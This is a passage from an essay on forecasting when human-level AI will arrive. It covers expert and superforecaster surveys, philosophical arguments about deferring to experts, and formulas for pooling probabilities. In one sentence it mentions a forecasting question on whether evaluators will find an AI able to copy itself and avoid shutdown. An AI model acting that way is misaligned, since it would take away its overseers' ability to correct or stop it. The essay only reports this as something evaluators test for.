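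*How We're Predicting AI* (Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, 2012) is sometimes cited as more direct evidence that AI experts know nothing special about timelines, but its comparison of experts with non-experts was wrong. The paper collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to 1950. It reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and that over a third of all the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the dataset did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column about how each person had arrived at their prediction, and they agreed that the comparison was mistaken. AI Impacts then sorted the predictions by the kind of person who had made them and found that the groups differed, with people working specifically on AGI expecting it sooner than other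 AI researchers did.

The correction removes an argument against the experts but doesn't show that they are right. Groups can give different dates because one knows more, or because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it. Nobody can yet tell which explanation is right by comparing the groups' accuracy. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed the research on long-range forecasting and, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is it so much to ask*, found no good data on whether good short-range forecasters are also good at long-range forecasts.

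FRI will get a first, very limited test in 2030. One of its tournament questions was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the experts will have given the correct outcome nine times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If he doesn't, the result will hardly distinguish the two groups, because they gave that outcome 91% and 99%.

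### The age of the answers

The 23% dates from the summer of 2025. By spring 2026, the panel's average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 had risen slightly. The panel rated that impact on the writer Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, on which credit cards are at level 7 (a technology of the decade) and the rise of humans is at level 10.

Some participants changed their forecasts by more than this small rise, in both directions. The Forecasting Research Institute found that 74% stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, while 15% raised it and 11% lowered it by more than a point. The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%. The most common choice among superforecasters changed from "technology of the decade", with 38%, to "technology of the century", with 43%, by spring 2026.

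Forecasts at the top of the scale changed less. The average expert's probability that AI will be at least a technology of the millennium by 2040 rose from 32% in 2025 to 35% in 2026. The median forecast for the rapid scenario had not changed by February 2026. So far, the experts have mainly become more confident that AI will be very important, and only slightly more inclined to think it will transform everything.

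If forecasts are unbiased, nobody should be able to predict which way they will change next. Someone who is sure they will raise their estimate next year should raise it now. Likewise, if the panel has been underestimating AI and can be expected to correct itself gradually, a reader of the survey can make the correction now instead of waiting for the next wave. One upward revision isn't enough to establish such a pattern, and 11% of the participants made a large downward revision. But that upward revision and the benchmark errors together make it somewhat more likely that the next revision will also be upward.

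In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of eight-hour freelance software jobs by the end of 2030. AI seems to have reached that level, or come close to it, more than four years early. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimated that the early version of Claude Mythos succeeds half of the time on tasks that are 16 hours long or longer. However, METR's tasks are tidier than most freelance work, and it considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. The moderate scenario, which requires AI to handle nearly all jobs of up to 40 hours, was still some distance away, since the same model reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of up to just over three hours.

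Software is only one part of the scenarios, and "slow" could still be the best match if robots and scientific research disappoint. But suppose someone started with the panel's figures and decided that recent progress had ruled out the slow scenario, with no new evidence about the other two. They would divide its 28% between the other two in proportion to their existing weights, raising the rapid scenario from 23% to 23/72, or about 32%, and the moderate one from 49% to 68%. To put the rapid scenario much above 32%, they would need evidence that favours it over the moderate one, such as AI doing years of research in months without human help.

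## Whether to defer to the experts or to one's own reasoning

Experts who misjudged benchmark scores and spent eight minutes on each question may still know more about AI than the person reading their answers. Someone who has followed the field for years and puts AGI by 2032 at 1%, or at 90%, has to decide how much weight to give a panel's opinion against their own reasoning. Philosophers have debated such decisions since the mid-2000s. Some think you should move your view a long way toward the views of people who are at least as well placed to judge as you are. Others think people's arguments should change your mind, but not the mere fact that they hold an opinion. You can also defer to particular experts on the points where they know more or reason better.

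### Why disagreement should lower your confidence

The standard example is a restaurant bill. Two friends divide it in their heads. They have done this many times and been right equally often, and neither is tired or drunk. One gets $43 each and the other gets $45. In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* (2011), the philosopher David Christensen says that the first friend should become much less confident in $43 and should hardly favour it over $45. Even his opponents usually agree about this case. He calls views that require large revisions "conciliatory" and views that let people hold firm "steadfast".

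The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2007 that you should give the opinion of someone as reliable as you the same weight as your own. If you could favour your own answer whenever you two disagreed, you could conclude after enough disagreements that you were the better judge, without ever having checked an answer.

Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) takes this much further. In his example, Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees. They discuss one tree until each knows all of the other's reasons, and Adam still thinks it 80% likely to be an oak while Beatrice thinks it 40% likely. An outsider who knows nothing about trees should say 60%, and over thousands of such disagreements he would do better by averaging than by always siding with either of them. Adam is in the same position as the outsider, except that one of the two opinions is his own. His reasons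 already produced his 80%, so he would count them twice if he also used them to move the average toward his own estimate.

Lewis concludes that you should give your own conviction no more weight than that of one other equally capable person, and less where experts know more than you do. Applied literally to LEAP, this rule gives an individual's view almost no weight. Adding one person who answers 0% to a panel of 339 that averages 23% lowers the average to 22.9%.

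Modesty of this kind allows extreme probabilities. Lewis puts the chance that anyone has ever achieved cold fusion at about 1 in 100,000 and the chance that extrasensory perception exists at about 1 in a million, because scientists overwhelmingly reject both. He would accept Bouchard's 1 in 10,000 for rapid AI progress if AI experts rejected that possibility as firmly as physicists reject cold fusion, but they don't.

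If a sceptic won't defer to AI experts because they are bad at forecasting, Lewis would ask why the sceptic would forecast any better. The experts' poor record favours the sceptic only if the sceptic's own record is better, and the biases that affect professionals may affect amateurs too. In LEAP's results so far, the experts' errors on mathematics and programming are a reason to trust them less, but most of their critics have no record at all. Because the experts expected too little progress, these errors don't support someone who expects even less.

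Modesty runs into trouble when applied to itself, because Lewis believes that most epistemologists reject views like his. He admits this and makes an exception for modesty. Christensen has the same difficulty with conciliationism, and told the interview site 3:16 AM that he is probably slightly more confident in it than it allows. This is awkward for the theory, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to trust their own judgment about AI.

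### Discounting experts on the very point in dispute

Christensen proposes a principle, which he calls Independence, that you may not use the reasoning behind your own opinion of a claim to decide how much another person's opinion of it should change yours. Without such a rule, anyone could dismiss any number of experts on the grounds that they are wrong. For example, someone who thinks that large language models cannot lead to AGI could reason that panelists who expect rapid progress must be overrating language models, that they therefore have poor judgment, and that their forecasts can be ignored.

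Independence still allows many criticisms of LEAP. Panelists may have misread the question, they answered quickly, and too many of them had ties to Effective Altruism. None of these criticisms depends on whether AGI is near or far. Bouchard is also convinced that METR's time horizons are not significant evidence about AGI. She may be right, but under Independence she can't trust panelists less for relying on the time horizons, because her view of that evidence is part of her case for the disputed forecast.

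Some answers seem too absurd to deserve any weight. In another version of the restaurant case, one friend says each share is $450, which is more than the whole bill, and Christensen accepts that the other friend may dismiss this. Bouchard treated the 23% in much the same way when she compared rapid progress with John F. Kennedy still being alive. But a single friend who says $450 is probably joking or unwell, and hundreds of experts can't all be joking or unwell. The closest comparable explanation for LEAP is that many panelists misunderstood the question. That would explain a strange average without assuming anything about AI, but it can't explain the rest of the evidence, such as the median expert's forecast of about 20% for a very demanding kind of AGI by 2039.

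It is harder to say how much of your own reasoning to set aside. Elga discussed two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Even if Ann sets aside her view of abortion, she will think Beth is wrong about most of the related questions and so a worse judge. Sceptics and optimists about AGI often disagree in the same way, about benchmarks, robots, the value of more computing power and what intelligence is. If a sceptic sets aside only her view of when AGI will arrive, she can still dismiss almost every optimist, but if she also sets aside her views on the related questions, she has little except job titles and citations to judge the optimists by.

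Philosophers have not settled where to draw this line. Christensen (2020), in *Formulating Independence*, grants that existing versions of the independence principle tend to be vague or ambiguous, and *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) presents counterexamples to two of them before proposing a third. For AI, a reasonable compromise is to judge people by their views on related questions whose answers are now known, because this doesn't require assuming who is right about AGI. A sceptic may trust a panelist less for having predicted a robot that never arrived, and an optimist may trust a panelist less for having thought that language models would never be good at complex mathematics.

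### The objection that this ignores good arguments

Independence can seem to require ignoring the evidence. Thomas Kelly, the best-known critic of equal weight, imagined two equally reliable people, whom Christensen calls Right and Wrong. Their shared evidence supports a probability of 20%, but Right says 20% and Wrong says 80%. If they give each other equal weight, both end at 50%, even though only Right reasoned well. In a second case, the evidence again supports 20%, but one person says 70% and the other 90%. On the equal-weight view, compromising on 80% seems reasonable, although neither person's estimate was close to what the evidence supports.

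Christensen agrees that 80% is not a rational belief for that pair. Conciliation is the right response to one piece of evidence, the other person's disagreement, but nobody should expect it to correct every earlier mistake. The original evidence, which Wrong misread, still gives him a reason to move further. Right made no mistake in moving to 50%, because her colleague's disagreement was real evidence, even though it misled her.

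Kelly's cases show that a panel can agree on a bad number. If nearly all AI experts have overlooked the same obstacle, their average will overlook it too, and a person who has seen it will become less accurate by moving toward them. But someone who has only imagined the obstacle feels just as sure. Christensen compares this to being in a trial of a drug that damages people's ability to do algebra without their noticing. He has a 50% chance of having taken it, and he has watched recordings of himself heatedly defending absurd answers. His feeling that the algebra is clear is almost no evidence that he is right, because he would have it either way. A colleague's answer can check his reasoning in a way that his own confidence can't. *More hope for conciliationism* argues that the conciliatory view probably follows if this sort of evidence about one's own reliability should affect one's beliefs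 at all.

In practice, how far to trust one's own reasoning depends on how often people who feel this certain, against this many experts, turn out to be right. Lewis thinks that even people with a reputation as good contrarians are right more often than chance but wrong more often than not, though this is his impression, not a measured rate. If he is roughly right, a sceptic with an excellent argument can keep a forecast well below the panel's, but not as low as 1 in 10,000.

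### Weighing reasons and not heads

In 2005, Kelly advised going back to the evidence. He argued that once you have seen everything the other person has seen, her different conclusion is not a further reason to change your mind. But by 2010 he thought that Right should move a little, though not as far as 50%.

Bouchard has a similar view of LEAP. She thought the best part of FRI's report was the handful of written explanations, and she would prefer long, open-ended interviews with experts to percentages. One panelist's explanation relied on METR's time horizons, and reading it showed her exactly where she and the panelist disagreed. She could not have learned this from the 23% figure. She argued that people should change their minds because of reasons, and that it would be "complete madness" for experts to keep updating on each other until they all gave the same number.

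Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, criticized what he called modest epistemology, or deferring to others over one's own reasoning, in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He thought people are drawn to it partly by self-doubt and worry about their social status. His main example was the Bank of Japan, which he believed had kept money too tight for years. Central bankers know far more about monetary policy than he does, but he argued that they had little to gain personally by getting it right, so an outsider who followed the better economists could reasonably conclude that the bank was wrong. He advises asking whether anyone in the system is rewarded for finding the right answer.

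AGI forecasting does badly on Yudkowsky's test. Researchers build careers on papers and products, and it will be decades before anyone can be rewarded for a correct forecast about 2050. An outsider who has worked on the question for a year could plausibly have thought about it more than most of the panel. But the test shows only that experts could easily be wrong, not in which direction, and it applies equally to the outsider, who isn't rewarded for accuracy either. The natural result is a wide range of uncertainty that excludes both 1 in 10,000 and 99%.

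Arguments are also harder to evaluate than they seem. Lewis points out that a beginner in economics can learn in a week the argument that a minimum wage must destroy jobs, and then discover that professional economists all know the argument and are still divided. Bouchard's argument from the huge amount of practice AlphaStar needed is more sophisticated, but AI researchers have known for years that their systems learn less efficiently than people. If most of them know this and still give AGI a substantial chance, her argument is less decisive than she thinks.

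Lewis suggests that anyone who thinks they have an argument the experts have missed should predict what the experts would believe after reading it, then show it to them. The sceptic and a critic could bet on the result by paying an expert to read the argument, with the critic covering the fee if the expert's opinion changes substantially and the sceptic covering it if not. FRI could do this on a larger scale by giving a random half of its panel a short, strong case against AGI by 2032 and comparing that half's forecasts with the rest. If the forecasts barely differed, the sceptic would have reason to doubt the argument's strength. Others would have reason to take it seriously if it halved the forecasts of those who read it.

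### Which experts to defer to

Deferring to experts is easiest when they agree, as they do about cold fusion. AGI forecasts differ depending on who makes them. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* collects forecasts from five groups.

| Group | Date of forecast | 25% chance of AGI by |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders of AI companies | January 2025 | 2026 |
| Forecasters on Metaculus | February 2026 | 2029 |
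| Samotsvety, a team of highly successful forecasters | 2023 | About 2029 |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | About 2032 |
| Superforecasters in FRI's tournament | 2022 | 2047 |

Some of this spread comes from definitions. The researchers were forecasting AI that can do every task, while the three groups of forecasters used a definition with four conditions, including skill with robots. Even so, someone who wants to defer to experts can get a date anywhere in a two-decade range by choosing which group to defer to. Lewis recognizes this problem. In the early 1940s, most explosives experts would have denied that a bomb thousands of times more powerful was coming, but physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said it was. An outsider choosing between them had to decide whether the question was about explosives or physics, which already requires some understanding of the subject.

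In 2004, the philosopher Ned Hall drew a distinction that makes this choice easier. Some people deserve deference because they have information you lack, and Hall calls them database experts. Others, whom he calls analyst experts, deserve it because they are better than you at working out what a given body of information implies. You can adopt a database expert's opinion unless you know something she doesn't. Deferring to an analyst expert means adopting the opinion she would have if she had your information.

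Company leaders are database experts about the next year or two, because they see new models first. 80,000 Hours notes that they have been among the most accurate about recent progress, although too optimistic, and that they need to raise money. Their private information helps much less with forecasts for 2040, because nobody has seen the models of 2040. Superforecasters are mainly analyst experts. Those in FRI's tournament gave their dates before ChatGPT came out, so the 2047 date in the table is out of date under Hall's rule. A reader needs the date those forecasters would give after seeing the models of 2026. LEAP is more useful here, because its superforecasters answered in 2025 and 2026.

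Economists have no inside knowledge of AI systems, but they know how slowly businesses adopted earlier technologies. This is a reason to give their forecasts more weight on when AI will do most jobs than on when it will be able to.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in 2001 how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence: the arguments they offer, how many other experts agree with them, what informed people think of their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. He thought track records might be the best of these. For AGI, credentials don't help much, since there are eminent people on every side, and financial interests are mostly a reason to doubt the earliest dates. The experts' track records are short and concern benchmarks.

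Goldman was also sceptical of judging a view by how many people hold it. If a guru has a hundred followers who believe whatever he says, their agreement adds no evidence beyond his own opinion. AI experts aren't followers in this sense, but many of them look at the same few charts. If fifty panelists independently extended METR's trend to 2030, their forecasts would agree closely, and a reader would learn little more than from one careful person doing the same.

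### When a respected minority agrees with you

Bouchard answered the panel's average mainly by citing some of the field's most distinguished researchers, who share her doubts. Yann LeCun has said that scaling up large language models cannot lead to AGI, and Richard Sutton has called them a dead end. Both have won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

The spread of expert opinion contains information that the median leaves out. A median of 20% could come from a panel in which everyone says 20%, or from one in which some say 1% and others 80%. The spread in the second panel is a sign that experts disagree about something basic, so a reader should be less confident in any one figure. 80,000 Hours similarly argues that if 30% of experts say an aeroplane will explode and 70% say it won't, the lack of consensus is no reason to board. That is an argument for taking precautions, and it applies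 to the optimistic minority as well as the sceptical one.

The existence of a sceptical minority makes a low forecast respectable, but you still have to account for the other experts. Suppose you are nearly sure that the sceptics are right and rapid progress is impossible, but you allow some chance that the median expert's 20% is correct. To stay at 1 in 10,000, you have to put that chance at no more than 1 in 2,000, because 20% of 1/2,000 is 1/10,000. Agreeing with LeCun is not enough to justify a forecast that low, because you also have to be almost certain that the other experts are wrong.

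LeCun and Sutton also don't support as much of Bouchard's forecast as she suggests. Their remarks are about one method, and imply a probability near zero for AGI by 2032 only if nobody will find another method in time or add what is missing to the current one. Bouchard thinks nobody will, because she believes AGI needs new fundamental science and knows of no case in which a field went from the earliest stage of a science to mature engineering in seven years. But that argument is hers, so LeCun's reputation doesn't support it. The same caution applies to a survey published in 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional society, in which 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI but were not asked for a date.

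LEAP's published quartiles don't show how many panelists gave the rapid scenario less than 1%, so Bouchard can't use them to tell how many share her doubts.

### What happens if everyone defers

Bouchard's remark about experts updating in circles points to a problem for modesty. Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people with identical priors can't disagree once their posteriors and their rationality are common knowledge among them. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* discusses this result and the doubts about applying it, especially about the assumption of identical priors. AI experts don't have identical priors, and they only partly know each other's opinions.

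When ordinary people defer to one another, they can end up agreeing without having learned anything. A reader commenting on *In defence of epistemic modesty* simulated a crowd that guesses the weight of a cow one person at a time, according to the rule

guess = D × (crowd's average so far) + (1 − D) × (own observation),

where D is the degree of deference. The reader found that the more people defer, the more slowly the crowd approaches the true weight. The loss can be large. With no deference, the average of 100 guesses typically has an error one-tenth as large as a single person's. If everyone after the first person defers by 90%, the error is about two-thirds of a single person's, so most of the benefit of asking a hundred people is gone. The guesses would also be close together, and the crowd would look far more certain than it should.

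Lewis answers that people should keep two credences, one based on the evidence alone and one that also takes other people's opinions into account. They should publish the first and act on the second. To see why, suppose that Adam thinks a claim is 80% likely, while Beatrice and Charlie each think it is 40% likely. The average is 53%. If Beatrice moves halfway to Adam before reporting her number, she reports 60% and the average rises to 60%, because Adam's opinion now counts one and a half times.

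By this standard, Bouchard was right to resist herding in what she published. A forecast of 1 in 10,000 is more useful to other people if it reflects her own analysis than if it already includes the Forum's opinions. If she made a mistake, it was to treat the same number as what she should believe all things considered. Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who argues for his own theory of the economy in public but says he would follow the consensus of economists if he became dictator. Someone in Bouchard's position could likewise argue against near-term AGI in print while choosing her career and donations as if the chance were several per cent. Lewis admits this may be psychologically hard, since few people want to spend years on an idea they think is probably wrong.

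LEAP does not separate the two numbers. On questions it can score, FRI rewards accuracy, so a sensible panelist will take other people's forecasts into account. For the scenario question, FRI even tells panelists to predict their colleagues' votes. Experts also read published surveys, and some will have adjusted their answers toward the last median. A few hundred answers therefore carry less information than a few hundred independent judgments, though nobody knows how much less. FRI could find out by asking panelists what they would have said without knowing anyone else's forecast, and then what they believe overall.

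### When forecasters exchange arguments

If the panel's numbers reflected good arguments, people who disagree should converge as they hear those arguments. FRI has twice had people with opposing views exchange arguments, both times about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Its 2022 tournament rewarded participants for persuasive arguments, but at the end the median AI expert still gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Critics said that participants had barely engaged with each other and that many had never met a good advocate for the other side.

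FRI designed its next study around those complaints. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics of the danger, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about it, most of them recommended by people at Open Philanthropy, the study's funder. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants argued on a forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. Most of the teaching was for the sceptics, who also got a reading list on AI risk and three sessions with specialists.

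| Median chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

The concerned group changed its forecasts more, but not mainly because of the sceptics. Six of its members lowered their forecasts, and three of them said governments and the public were taking AI more seriously than they had expected. Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

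Misunderstanding doesn't explain this well. In a survey at the end, each side's list of the other's best arguments was much the same as the other side's own list. The two sides also looked for questions about events before 2030 whose answers would bring them closer together. One of the best was whether evaluators such as METR would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would reduce the typical gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, on average. Expected changes like this are small partly because of arithmetic. A person at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later reaching 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

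One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* considered the outcome a very bad sign for the concerned side. The commenter wrote that if a long argument can't persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, it is not good enough to overcome the usual presumption against long arguments about the future. How bad a sign this is depends on whether a sound argument would have persuaded them. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics tended to distrust arguments with many theoretical steps and wanted to see real demonstrations of danger. Even a sound argument would probably not have persuaded such people, so their response is weak evidence about this one.

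Other adversarial collaborations have often ended without a clear winner too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on scholars from various fields who had taken part in such projects. About 34% said that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% said that nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. FRI's project had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed strongly, so its result doesn't show how a typical AI expert responds to arguments.

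The study shows even less about dates for AGI, because the two sides hardly disagreed about whether very capable AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would surpass human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Nobody has yet run a similar study in which people who give AGI by 2032 a 1% chance and people who give it 50% spend two months trying to convince each other.

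The study counts against the hope that reading experts' reasons can replace looking at their numbers. Participants knew each other's reasons well, yet the two groups' final forecasts still differed more than 150-fold. Both groups were willing to defer, but mostly to people whose judgment they already trusted. For each group, one of the most informative questions about the future was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because participants would take such a change as a sign that important new information had appeared.

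## How far to move: the calculation

Someone who decides to give the experts some weight still has to calculate how far to move their own forecast. There are several ways to do this, and the same person using the same survey can get answers that differ by a factor of more than 100.

Three hypothetical readers illustrate where the methods give different results. Before seeing the survey, Ruth gives rapid progress by the end of 2030 a 0.01% chance, the same as Bouchard's 1 in 10,000. Paul gives it 10% and Vera 60%. The calculations use 23% as the experts' probability, although some panelists were probably forecasting votes and the list of scenarios may have pulled their answers toward one-third. A lower reading of 5% appears near the end.

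Most of the arithmetic is easier with odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Paul's 10% is odds of 1 to 9, Vera's 60% is 3 to 2, and the experts' 23% is 23 to 77, or about 0.30.

### Two ways of averaging

Pooling means combining several people's probabilities by a fixed rule. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) reviewed the rules statisticians had proposed for groups seeking consensus and for people consulting experts. The simplest is linear pooling, which averages the probabilities. It is also the most common, in fields from meteorology to medical diagnosis, according to *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*.

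The main alternative is logarithmic pooling, which averages the logarithms of the odds. For two forecasts, this means multiplying the odds and taking the square root. Ruth's odds are 1 to 9,999 and the experts' are about 1 to 3.3, so the result is about 1 to 183, or 0.54%.

| Reader | Before | Average of probabilities | Average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.01% | 11.5% | 0.54% |
| Paul | 10% | 16.5% | 15.4% |
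| Vera | 60% | 41.5% | 40.1% |

Paul and Vera get almost the same answer from both rules, but Ruth's two answers differ by a factor of 21. When she averages probabilities, her own number hardly matters, because 0.01% is tiny next to 23%. She would still end at 11.5% if she had started at one in a million. When she averages log-odds, each tenfold drop in her starting number counts about the same, so starting at one in a million would take her to 0.05%.

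Averaging probabilities makes sense if Ruth thinks that either she or the panel has the right number and that each is equally likely to have it. The 50% chance that 23% is right then contributes 11.5 percentage points to her average. *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends this rule for combining models with mutually exclusive assumptions, such as one in which transformative AI comes from today's kind of model and another in which it comes from emulated beings. It recommends averaging log-odds when combining forecasts from people who have each considered everything they know.

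Log-odds measure the strength of evidence. Relative to even odds, Ruth's evidence against rapid progress amounts to 9,999 to 1, and the experts' amounts to 3.3 to 1. Logarithmic pooling gives an intermediate strength of 183 to 1, which is reasonable if both sides have seen real evidence and neither is simply wrong.

The rules also differ in whether it matters if Ruth pools before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose a research result comes out next spring that is ten times as likely if rapid progress is on the way as if it isn't. Ruth could pool with the experts now and update on the result later, or she and the experts could each update first and then pool. With log-odds she gets 5.2% either way. With probabilities she gets 56.5% if she pools first and 37.5% if she pools afterwards. Genest, McConway and Schervish, in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, call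 rules that give the same answer in either order "externally Bayesian". Genest's earlier paper, *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (1984), showed that under certain conditions only logarithmic pooling has this property.

Linear pooling may still be right for Ruth. The experts anticipated the new result better than she did, so if one of the two original numbers is right, the result is also evidence that it was theirs. She should then give the experts more than half the weight, which happens automatically if she pools the numbers before updating. Her mistake would be to keep the weights equal after seeing the result.

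Logarithmic pooling has its own weakness, because one extreme answer can outweigh many ordinary ones. If Ruth joins nine people who all say 23%, the average probability falls to 20.7%, but the log-odds average falls to 11.8%. If she had typed 0%, the log-odds result would be 0% whatever the others said. *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* therefore advises removing badly calibrated outliers before using the rule, but Ruth would first have to decide whether she is one of them.

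Track records don't settle the choice either. The same post reports that averaging log-odds beat averaging probabilities in both of the large evaluations its author knew of. But *Combining forecasts* (1989), a review of the research, concluded that simple methods often do reasonably well compared with complex ones. Testing whether people like Ruth should end at 11.5% or 0.5% would take a great many questions with answers as extreme as hers, because if 100 events each have a 0.5% chance, most likely none will happen.

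### Treating the survey as evidence

Instead of mixing the experts' number with her own, a reader can treat it as data, much as she would treat a thermometer reading. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, trace this approach to work by Winkler in 1968 and Morris in 1974. The calculation is Bayes' theorem in its odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

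The likelihood ratio is the probability of the survey result if rapid progress is coming, divided by its probability if it isn't. A ratio of 2 doubles a person's odds of rapid progress, a ratio of 1/2 halves them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

Readers who agree on the likelihood ratio all move their forecasts in the same direction. If the survey is evidence for rapid progress, Ruth, Paul and Vera should all raise their forecasts, even though Vera is already far above the experts. Pooling would lower Vera's forecast and raise the other two. Averaging probabilities moves Ruth as much as a likelihood ratio of 1,300 to 1 for rapid progress would, and moves Vera as much as a ratio of about 2 to 1 against it. Such different ratios make no sense if both are asking what the survey shows about AI, but they can if each is using the experts to correct her own judgment.

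To find the ratio, a reader has to know what the experts would have said without their special evidence. Easwaran and colleagues give the example of friends planning a beach day in Southern California, where it is sunny 80% of the time. A friend who says there is an 80% chance of sun on Saturday has added no evidence. A friend who says 60% has probably seen a forecast of clouds, so her answer is evidence against sun even though she thinks sun is more likely than not.

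The same applies to the 23%. If b is the probability the experts would have started from and q is the one they report, then

likelihood ratio = [q / (1 − q)] / [b / (1 − b)].

If the experts started at 5% and moved to 23%, their odds of rapid progress rose from 0.053 to 0.30, a ratio of about 5.7. If they started at 50%, their odds fell from 1 to 0.30, and the same 23% is evidence against rapid progress.

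| Experts' starting point | Likelihood ratio | Ruth | Paul | Vera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.7 | 0.06% | 39% | 89% |
| 10% | 2.7 | 0.03% | 23% | 80% |
| 23% | 1 | 0.01% | 10% | 60% |
| 50% | 0.3 | 0.003% | 3% | 31% |

Paul ends at exactly 23% if the experts started where he did. Easwaran and colleagues describe the situation in which this is right. Two people agree on a probability, then one gathers more evidence while the other learns nothing. The one who learned nothing should adopt the other's new probability. For Ruth to defer completely in this way, the experts would have to have started at 0.01%, as she did, and their evidence would have to multiply the odds by about 3,000.

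Vera's rise to 89% would be correct if her reasons were entirely separate from the experts', though it looks absurd because they are much less confident than she is. In a less surprising example from Christensen, which Easwaran and colleagues borrow, a doctor is 97% confident in a dose and learns that an equally good colleague has independently reached 96%. The first doctor should become more confident, and multiplying the two odds gives 99.9%. But Vera has probably read the same papers as the experts and watched the same models improve. Her 60% already includes most of the evidence that moved them, so the 89% counts that evidence twice.

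Easwaran and colleagues propose a simple rule that they call Upco, short for "updating on the credences of others". A person with probability p who meets someone with probability q moves to

pq / [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)].

This rule just multiplies the two people's odds, so it is the 50% row of the table. Any answer below 50% lowers the reader's forecast. The rule is meant as a shortcut for people who can't work out a full likelihood ratio, and it lets the reader choose a different break-even point when 50% is unsuitable. 50% is too high here, because few people would give a detailed story about superhuman AI by 2030 an even chance before looking at any evidence.

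The break-even point also depends on how the reader divides up the possibilities, just as the experts' answers may have. Suppose Paul gives the slow and moderate scenarios 45% each. His 10% for "rapid" falls to 6% if he applies Upco to all three scenarios, but to 3% if he applies it to only "rapid" and "not rapid". Easwaran and colleagues suggest using the coarser division when the other person's opinion is informative only about that division.

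Nobody has published a starting point for LEAP's experts. The panel's two other groups can serve as rough stand-ins, though neither consists of experts without evidence. If the public's 26% is the starting point, the ratio is 0.85, which makes the experts' figure very weak evidence against rapid progress. Using the superforecasters' 14% instead gives a ratio of 1.8, which would raise Paul's forecast to 17%.

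A reader can also estimate the ratio directly by asking what she would have expected a survey to find. Paul might think that an expert panel in 2025 would have had a 40% chance of averaging between 15% and 30% if rapid progress were coming, and a 35% chance if it weren't. The ratio is then 40/35, or about 1.14, and he moves from 10% to about 11%. These numbers are invented, but a middling survey figure typically leads to a small change like this. An average of 2% or 80% would have been much stronger evidence.

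An advantage of multiplying odds is that the result doesn't depend on the order in which people read the forecasts. If Paul averages his 10% with the experts' 23%, then averages the result with the superforecasters' 14%, he ends at 15.3%. If he reads the superforecasters' forecast first, he ends at 17.5%, because averaging gives half the weight to whatever he reads last. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, argue for multiplying odds because order doesn't affect the result. In their example, someone who is 40% confident reads a columnist who is 80% confident. Averaging gives 60%, while multiplying odds gives 73%.

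Whether to multiply or average depends mainly on how much evidence the two sides share. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) base the choice between geometric pooling (another name for the logarithmic rule) and multiplicative pooling on whether people's probabilities rest on shared or private information. If Paul and the experts have no information in common, multiplying adds their evidence to his. If they have all read the same things, there is nothing to add, and averaging better handles the chance that somebody misread them. Most people who follow AI closely are nearer to the second case, so they should be wary of any result in the table that moves them away from the experts.

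### When the survey contains nothing new

Someone who already knew what the experts think shouldn't update when a survey confirms it. If Paul had expected a figure between 20% and 25% no matter how AI turns out, the likelihood ratio is 1 and his forecast stays at 10%.

This doesn't fully excuse Ruth. Suppose she knew before opening the report that experts gave rapid progress about 20%, and planned to average her number with theirs. She could then predict that her forecast would soon be about 10%, so it should have been about 10% already. Averaging is a consistent plan only for someone who expects the experts' answer to match her own on average. *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating* (Genest and Schervish, 1985) shows that a weighted average agrees with Bayes' theorem for a person who has specified only the average answer she expects from the experts, and who wants her method to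 meet a consistency condition.

Already knowing the experts' views therefore justifies leaving a forecast unchanged only if the reader took those views into account when she formed it. If Ruth knew the views and dismissed them as irrelevant, the new survey adds little, but she still has to defend dismissing them.

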